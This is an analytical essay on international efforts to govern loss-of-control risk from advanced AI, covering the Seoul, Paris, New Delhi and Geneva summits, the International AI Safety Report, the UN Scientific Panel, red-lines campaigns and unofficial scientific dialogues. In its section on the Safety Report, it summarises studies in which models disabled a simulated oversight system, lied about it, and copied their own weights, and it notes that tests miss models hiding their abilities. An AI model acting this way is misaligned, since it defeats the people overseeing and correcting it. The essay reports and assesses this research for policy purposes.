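Ministers wrote "capability or propensity" to cover both, because a model might be able to deceive its overseers without tending to. Elsewhere they listed safeguards and "deployment contexts" among the criteria for judging risk. The statement therefore touches all three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control (goal, capability and surroundings). Ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment and named "meaningful human oversight" as a safeguard that developers should put in place.

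They were more cautious about what governments would do. Ministers said they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further and described the governments as setting red lines. The governments had agreed only to look for thresholds, and the Paris statement nine months later contained none.

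The companies went further than the ministers, at least on paper. On 21 May, the day before the ministers signed their statement, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, which did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK later added more companies to the list.

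The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, sets out a procedure. Each company would:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable", explain how it chose them, and check how close each model comes.
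3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish all this as a safety framework before the Paris summit, and keep the public informed about how it carries the framework out.

The fourth promise is remarkable for a commercial company because it covers development as well as sale. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In form, this comes close to stage 5, obligations that others can check. But the two governments appointed no one to check, and each company sets its own thresholds, with only "input" from trusted parties such as its home government. A company may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial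 secrets.

Some of the people most worried about loss of control had mixed feelings about the commitments. *New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called them more real than almost any other kind that companies might have made, and welcomed the participation of Mistral and a Chinese firm. But the post regretted that the text contained nothing on alignment, control or scheming, which is when a model hides its aims from its developers. The text also didn't cover what companies do with their models internally before release, where much of the risk may lie. And a company could publish a nearly meaningless framework without anyone noticing. The phrase "severe risks" is broad enough to include loss of control, but a company that wrote thresholds only for biological weapons and cyberattacks could still claim to have met its commitments.

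### Paris and the change in Washington

The change began before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, so his return cannot be the whole explanation. The word "safety" had already disappeared from the summit's title in Seoul, where the hosts gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. The ministers' statement from May 2024 calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit in France", so President Emmanuel Macron's government had chosen the new name about six months before the American election.

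The French hosts arranged the programme around themes that included the future of work, innovation and culture, and AI in the public interest. They had economic reasons to do so. France has a leading AI developer, Mistral, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then announced €200 billion for Europe.

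Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who attended the Paris summit, described the effect in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned, took place in a back room. The opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley process, but he also noticed that speakers said little about present harms. This suggests that the summit's focus had moved from risk to investment more than from future risks to current ones.

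The change of US administration then made a bad result for advocates worse. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also warned governments to be suspicious when large established companies ask for safety rules, because such rules can protect them from competitors.

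Vance's argument is worth taking seriously, because the heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement and were helping to write the safety commitments. Rules with fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more than large ones. It is less clear that the Bletchley agenda would have burdened small firms in this way, since the Seoul commitments applied only to frontier models, which few small firms can afford to build.

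The United States and Britain then refused to sign the Paris statement. According to a report in the Times that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the Americans had stipulated that the text must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Many observers thought its language on diversity and inclusion was another obstacle. The British government gave a different reason, saying that the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Some commentators suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with the United States, but Downing Street denied this. Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union, according to Business Standard.

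British policy was changing too. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a "sharp turn" from the approach of 2023. TIME had pointed out a month before Paris that the new Labour government, which hoped that AI would revive a weak economy, had little reason to antagonise the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as still saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", but this put the subject back at stage 1, where it comes up in speeches.

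### New Delhi and the case for access first

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, in New Delhi. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governing AI also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, the poorer countries that most lack computing power, skilled people, data and money. His officials organised the New Delhi summit around seven themes, which they called chakras. Six concerned skills, social inclusion, energy, science, the sharing of AI resources and economic growth, and one concerned trust.

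The argument for this order of priorities is strong. A handful of companies in two countries would create the danger of losing control of AI, and a government in Nairobi or Dhaka can do almost nothing to prevent it. That government can help with electricity, connections, training and the price of computing, and its citizens lose out every year it does not. The signatories in New Delhi called affordable connectivity and robust digital infrastructure "prerequisites" for using AI. Officials from poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules will limit who can have the technology. Indian governments have refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they consider its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory, and controls on frontier AI could create a similar division.

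Campaigners in rich countries make a related argument about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) the sole focus. It argues that the movements behind that focus, effective altruism and longtermism, receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this view, a summit about losing control of future systems flatters the companies by assuming they will succeed in building them.

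The New Delhi approach attracted far more governments than Bletchley's. The declaration's first list of endorsers has 87 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91. The United States and Britain endorsed it after refusing to endorse the Paris summit's statement. A promise of "industry-led voluntary measures" was easy for Vance's government to accept. Broad support is worth having, but it is weaker evidence of agreement when the declaration commits governments to so little.

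The companies' promises changed in the same direction. At the Indian summit, leading developers and Indian firms agreed to two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Under the first, they would share evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence is useful to finance ministries, and the promise may be easier to keep than those made in Seoul. But in Seoul companies had said when they would stop building a model, and the evidence-sharing promise would not require them to stop.

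The Indian summit also took place in February 2026, before that summer's AI incidents. Governments had not yet seen an event like the Hugging Face breach, so a host who doubted that loss of control was urgent could defend that view more easily than in September.

### A separate track for advanced AI

Advocates usually reply that other forums already deal with access. The OECD, the G7 and the UN all work on the wider effects of AI, but Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that no forum except the summits concentrates on the most capable systems. If the summits become general meetings too, those systems will again have no forum of their own. Advocates can also respond to the argument about powerlessness by saying that because Kenya and Bangladesh cannot stop a failure in a Californian data centre, they have an interest in a forum that presses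 the governments that can.

After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, arguing that it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought that covering extreme risk, growth, inclusion and present harms at one meeting would create friction between their supporters and weaken the results for each. He proposed dedicated processes for safety and security, starting with the British and American safety institutes, then widening to allies and using states such as Singapore as intermediaries with China. He argued that this should suit Vance's government better, because a narrow focus on frontier models leaves the rest of the economy alone.

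Ó hÉigeartaigh expected cooperation to begin with the danger that criminals and other non-state groups use powerful models to attack infrastructure or commit fraud, since China, the United States and Britain all have so much to protect. Governments could cooperate on this kind of misuse for years without discussing loss of control and whether their own companies can prevent it, although habits of sharing test results might help later.

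The plan by Velasco and colleagues keeps everything inside the summit series but divides it. They wrote it shortly before Paris, after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and the others include Chinese scholars, Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, though the paper warns that not every author agrees with every recommendation. The main proposals are:

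- Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI capabilities, or with legal authority over leading developers, and the developers would join as members or observers.
- Track 2 would deal with AI in the public interest. Many more countries could take part, and each host would set the agenda.
- The previous, current and next hosts would work as a "troika", with a multi-year plan for Track 1, and members would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on bids, with some rotation between regions.
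- A small permanent staff would serve successive hosts, and ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to follow up on promises.

These changes address a lack of continuity between summits. A new host can drop the previous host's subject, as France did, and nobody was responsible for checking what became of the Seoul ministers' thresholds. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of what a clearly defined scope can achieve. They also considered devoting the whole series to the safety of advanced AI, but warned that governments might see such a series as preoccupied with the downsides.

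A separate track has two problems. Only Track 1 members could choose the hosts or bid to host, so the countries with the least AI would have less say over the summits than they have now, which is what supporters of access-first complain about. Track 1 members would also set its agenda, and the United States would be one of them. A government that wanted the words "existential risk" out of a communiqué in early 2025 would have objected in Track 1 too. A separate track protects the subject from hosts who prefer other topics, but it can do little about a leading power that does not want to discuss it. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts this limit when he says that any realistic cooperation needs American support, though he thought a major security incident might change minds.

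### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at Palexpo in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with a UN-backed conference on practical uses of AI. President Guy Parmelin announced it in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who directed CERN until 2025, is the Swiss delegate leading preparations. The budget is about 6 million Swiss francs, and organisers say sponsors will not get undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

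The motto of the Geneva summit, planned for June 2027, is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Neither priority mentions loss of control, though the second could cover it. Albert Rösti, the responsible Swiss minister, spoke for some 40 countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. The threats he listed were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wants the summit to focus on how developing countries can take part.

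Two parts of the Swiss plan resemble the reformers' ideas. According to NDTV, Rösti wants "stable and effective processes" for governments to talk about AI. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that he also told a Swiss industry meeting in September he hopes for a joint declaration in Geneva, which governments would develop further a year later at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. Successive hosts would then work on the same text for the first time since Seoul.

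On substance, Rösti is closer to New Delhi. He told the same meeting that companies should write their own standards for trustworthy AI and that the state should do only as much as necessary. After a summer of alarm about the speed of AI development, Blick asked him whether the Swiss government was underestimating the danger. He replied that he did not want to stifle innovation and saw it as a good sign that the large American companies had chosen to slow down by themselves.

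## What do scientific reports and public statements achieve?

The governments at Bletchley also asked experts for a scientific report on advanced AI, and the experts have kept publishing it regardless of which subject the next summit host preferred. Advocates have also relied on public statements, which private individuals sign and send to governments without being asked.

### How an official assessment puts a risk on record

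Ministers can ignore an open letter more easily than an assessment that their own government asked for and that an adviser they nominated has read in draft. Diplomats can cite the assessment without first arguing about whether the danger exists, and journalists can later ask ministers what they did in response. When the UN Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

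A scientific report can describe a risk without any government accepting its findings. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report both carry disclaimers that their contents are not the views of governments, so a minister can praise the work and leave its findings out of the next communiqué. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote a foreword to the second edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). He described thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a set precaution if its model reaches a set capability, as a practical approach. The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi the month the report was published mentions neither.

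### The International AI Safety Report

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the report and put the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute. Britain will keep providing the secretariat until a long-term international home is agreed, according to the UK government (2025). The founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require an open and publicly known process. The UK government used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one of its models. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

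The countries invited to the Bletchley summit can each nominate an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, as can the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The advisers comment on the content and promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's membership notice for the report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated someone, including China. The United States, which has the most leading AI developers, did not nominate anyone, although American academics helped to write the report.

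The drafting has four steps:

1. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, drafts the chapters.
2. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
3. The government nominees read a combined draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
4. The writers decide which comments to accept. The nominees give technical feedback only, and Bengio has the final responsibility.

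The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, and drops earlier subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Loss of control is now one of eight risks with its own section.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous full edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, so the new definition also covers some cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The section then reviews the evidence for the three conditions that Bengio uses elsewhere (capability, goal and surroundings).

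On capability, the writers cite a laboratory test in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about it when confronted. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

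Bengio and colleagues describe how a system can learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues point to much the same factors in a system's surroundings as Stix and colleagues do, such as its access and permissions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but that preparing for the risk could take a long time.

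The report openly describes how experts disagree. Some think loss of control is implausible, because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is a plausible outcome. The report traces this dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. This helps a minister see what kind of evidence would change minds. But the report doesn't say how many experts hold each view, so a reader cannot tell whether the doubters are a tenth of the field or half of it.

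Even a yearly report on AI is hard to keep up to date. To show how well models could copy themselves, Bengio and colleagues used British government tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, models that were both at least a year old by February 2026. They also wrote that AI could not yet work on its own for long periods. The Hugging Face breach happened only months later, and officials who relied on the February report had little warning of it.

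### The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 provides for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society. The Panel supplies the evidence for this discussion and can also issue short briefs between its annual reports, as it did on loss of control in September 2026.

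More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the General Assembly had confirmed the members and that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (SpaceDaily). The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the Panel.

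Less than five months later, the Panel finished its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It says the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act. One reason is that current safety tests cannot dependably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The Panel also points to a feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and if this speeds up progress, the resulting systems may be harder to control.

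The UN Panel's report is less explicit about disagreement than the Safety Report. It carries a disclaimer that the text is a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. It also lists seven examples of areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and AI-assisted biological weapons. Loss of control is not among them, even though the Safety Report had described expert opinion on its likelihood as varying greatly. Because these are only examples, the omission does not prove that the Panel is confident about loss of control, but a diplomat who reads only the Panel's report will not learn how divided experts are.

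The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Safety Report. Their agreement about loss of control is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel's report came out. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori) includes interviews, held before the meeting, with its co-chairs, ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador. The interviews show how differently diplomats and scientists ranked the problems. Bengio warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm on its own, while Tammsaar talked about propaganda and about developing countries falling too far behind to catch up, and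 López about countries that still lack connectivity. Switzerland's Albert Rösti, speaking at the Dialogue on behalf of some 40 countries, also left loss of control out of the threats he listed. The Panel had put loss of control on record, but that did not make it a priority for those governments.

### Comparison with the climate panel

Officials and journalists often present the UN Panel as AI's version of the IPCC. The three bodies actually work quite differently.

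| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six full assessments in 37 years | An interim and two full editions within 27 months of Bletchley | First report ten months after the resolution; a fuller one due in 2027 |
| Choice of experts | Governments and organisations nominate; a bureau of experts selects | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly confirmed 40 members from a large pool |
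| Government approval | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | None; nominees comment on drafts | None; the Panel decides the content |
| Treatment of disagreement | Fixed terms tied to likelihood scales; recorded dissent | Opposing views described in words | A general disclaimer |

The approval step explains much of the difference. It slows the IPCC down, but a government that has accepted every line of a summary cannot easily dispute the science later. Neither AI body has that advantage. To secure political buy-in, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would approve the final report and could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. The Oxford group defended voting because an AI panel covers an unusually broad range of issues, and because the General Assembly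 also decides its most important questions by two thirds. The UN did not follow this advice, and the Panel had full discretion over its first report.

For loss of control, publishing the Safety Report without political approval was probably the better choice. Governments could have used an approval process to remove the subject, much as American officials reportedly insisted that the Paris summit's statement leave out existential risk. But without that process, governments have less of a stake in the result. Bommasani thinks the Safety Report should stick to assembling evidence and leave consensus-building to others, because assembling the evidence already takes its team many months.

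Even a report written independently of governments may depend on them for funding and support. The Safety Report depends on a secretariat in one government's institute, and that government has since shifted its focus from safety to security. The UN Panel has a broader base of support, but any change to its mandate would go through the General Assembly.

### The Singapore Consensus as a research agenda

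Scientists can agree on what to study even when they disagree about how likely loss of control is. In May 2026 the Singapore government gathered researchers for its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, presents the outcome. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in a personal capacity. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

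On loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so the contributors also want ways for people to check that this supervision works. They added a heading on society's ability to withstand failures because they no longer expect prevention to be enough.

Competing companies and countries can sign up to a list of research priorities because they often lose little competitive advantage by doing research on managing risks. The contributors describe their text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it obliges nobody to fund anything. They also admit that more research would not have prevented many recent AI incidents, because companies already had methods that could have prevented them but lacked incentives to use them. This limit matters more for diplomats.

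### The red-lines call and its deadline

Public statements are simpler to produce than scientific reports. Organisers write a short text, collect signatures and release it when officials are likely to be paying attention. The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement worked this way, and later organisers tried to be more specific about what governments should do.

Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025, during the meeting for its 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The totals later passed 300 people and 90 organisations. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised the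 call with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow at all, with strong enforcement. The organisers did not ask them to endorse any particular ban, but the call's website gives examples. Two of these directly concern loss of control. One would ban systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and the other would ban systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of them.

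The organisers would count either of two outcomes by the deadline as success, though both are much less than the call demands. The General Assembly could adopt a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a treaty. Before that, the organisers hoped the New Delhi summit would endorse some first red lines and the Geneva Dialogue would define more.

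Governments are on course to miss the deadline, even by this lighter test. The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. The leaders' Call for Control of September 2026 came closest in substance. Its 22 signatories asked UN members to consider an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross set thresholds. But the Call names no thresholds and is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November, governments and seven companies backed a French appeal that covers testing for loss of control, but the French announcement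 included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres was still urging states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027.

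The campaign has still reached some officials. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In the week of the launch, Finland's foreign minister and Singapore's digital minister spoke at a New York event where the organisers presented the call (Communications of the ACM, *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*). A year later, Finland's president helped to launch the Call for Control, and Singapore's prime minister signed it. These events do not prove that the campaign influenced either country, since the ministers' quoted remarks dealt with human rights and public trust, and Singapore had worked on loss of control since Bletchley.

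The organisers' own account of their progress needs to be read with some caution. In a passage on events since the launch, they name Vice-President Vance and Pope Francis among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance is best known in this debate for warning in Paris against heavy regulation.

### The superintelligence statement and the Rome Declaration

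In October 2025, a month after the red-lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people who rarely support the same causes, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. Tens of thousands of members of the public also signed.

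The text was a single sentence with no deadline and no forum for discussing it, so foreign ministries had nothing specific to answer. No official response can be traced. American policy has since moved the other way. In the same speech of September 2026, Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in".

Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted the *Rome Declaration* (2026) at the Vatican's Borgo Laudato Si' in July 2026. The declaration calls on governments not to permit "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor and stop it. It also asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible by setting up shared ways to verify what each is doing, and it backs the UN Panel.

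Most of the declaration's remaining demands concern nuclear weapons, including a treaty to prevent the reckless use of AI in launch systems. The laureates have long experience with nuclear weapons, and the public listens to them on the subject. But these demands also tie AI safety to nuclear disarmament, which every nuclear-armed government resists. There is no traceable official response to this declaration either. Governments later called for independent testing, as the declaration had, but so many others had already done so that nobody can attribute those calls to the laureates.

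### Objections and replies

Critics of public statements point out that organisers choose whom to invite and print only the names of those who agree. Three hundred signatures show that some prominent people are worried, but not what share of experts is. Most of the politicians on the red-lines list are also out of office, which makes it easier for them to sign. Advocates can reply that the list brings together signatories who are usually on different sides of the debate, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of security, the Chinese developer Z.ai and a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. This answers the charge that only one camp is worried, but a survey of a representative sample would be better evidence of how widely experts share the concern.

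Signing a statement also commits people to very little. The heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023 and went on building more powerful models, and nobody who signs a call for red lines has to stop doing anything. A more specific text commits its signatories to more, but fewer people sign it, which is presumably why the red-lines organisers left the lines undefined. A statement can still matter because of who uses it afterwards. The extinction statement made it easier for Sunak to take up an unusual subject without losing respectability, though he already wanted to hold a summit. When the red-lines call was published, the American government did not want an agreement, and more signatures would probably not have changed that.

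A more serious objection is that such statements hide disagreement. According to Communications of the ACM, the physicist Anthony Aguirre told the New York event that the red-lines call represented "a very strong consensus". Four months later, Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion on loss of control was sharply divided. Both can be right if people who disagree about the likelihood of loss of control still support some of the same precautions, but the signatures alone cannot show that they do.

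Advocates reply that governments often act before experts agree, and that they may have to if the harm could be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. They do not say which mistake is worse, and the answer depends partly on the measure. Independent testing would be useful even if the sceptics are right, while a ban on developing superintelligence could be very costly if they are.

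Writing scientific reports and signing public statements can also create a conflict when the same people do both. Bengio and Ressa co-chair a UN Panel whose mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and both signed the red-lines call months before their appointment. A government that dislikes the Panel's findings on loss of control can now easily dismiss them by pointing to the signatures, without discussing the evidence. The co-chairs' defenders can reply that experts on climate or tobacco also hold views about policy, that 38 other members share responsibility for the text, and that the signatures are public.

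## What do unofficial talks and approaches to legislators achieve?

Some advocates would rather talk to a few people at a time than publish a statement. They meet members of parliament, officials who are preparing a summit, and foreign scientists who can brief their own governments. These conversations leave less of a public record than an open letter, and most accounts of them come from the people who organised them.

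### How unofficial talks are meant to work

Unofficial talks bring together scientists, former officials and other private persons from countries whose governments find it hard to talk directly. Diplomats call them Track 2 talks, a label unrelated to the second track that Velasco and colleagues proposed for the AI summits. They usually go like this:

1. Organisers invite people whom their own governments listen to but who do not negotiate for them. A retired vice-minister or the head of a research institute is ideal, because a serving diplomat would have to repeat the official position.
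2. The participants meet in private, often under the Chatham House rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They can try out an idea, or admit a weakness in their own side's case, without committing anyone.
3. They write a short text that most or all of them can sign.
4. They take the text to officials, who can borrow from it without naming the source or ignore it without offending another government.

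Scientists suit this role because people trust them. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts rated researchers and civil society groups as the most trustworthy participants in AI governance and companies as the least, but thought that researchers and civil society lacked the power to shape the outcome.

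The results are hard to judge because the talks are private. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, worked with the Carnegie Endowment and four other institutes to hold a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the participants' continents and professions, but under the Chatham House rule nobody may report who changed their mind.

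### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

The best-known model is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The conferences and one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

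Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the part Pugwash played in the test-ban negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 and could not agree about underground tests, because instruments could not always tell them from earthquakes. Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, which the Soviet government called spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, that would reduce the need for inspections. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

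An idea from a private meeting had become an official offer in three months. Few cases of unofficial influence are as well documented, but the offer did not lead to an agreement. The Americans wanted more inspections, and in August 1963 the three governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect cheating from outside without the black boxes.

The same negotiation also shows a danger of informal talks, which is that without an agreed record, each side can remember being offered the concession it hoped for. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague the United States would accept two to four inspections a year, and Kennedy had to write back that this was a misunderstanding.

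Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied these contacts, argued that scientists struggled to get a hearing in the centralised Soviet system, but that those who reached the leader could have a large effect. China's system is also centralised, so the same may be true of Chinese scientists today.

Fujimoto and Benz draw a more modest lesson from the Cold War. They suspect it is too early for AI arms control and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. Ebner and colleagues likewise think governments could soon cooperate on reporting incidents and on a shared classification of risks, because neither requires them to reveal sensitive details.

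### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest counterpart to Pugwash for AI. Four scientists convened the first one: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao, who is China's only Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI developers, supports the series, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

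| Meeting | What participants agreed on loss of control | Officials who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Countries must coordinate to stop "uncontrolled" frontier development from creating unacceptable risks | None named |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive | Senior Chinese officials |
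| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity; states should prepare for emergencies together | A group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Some current systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine human control | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | A later risk, after cyberattacks and biological misuse | None named |

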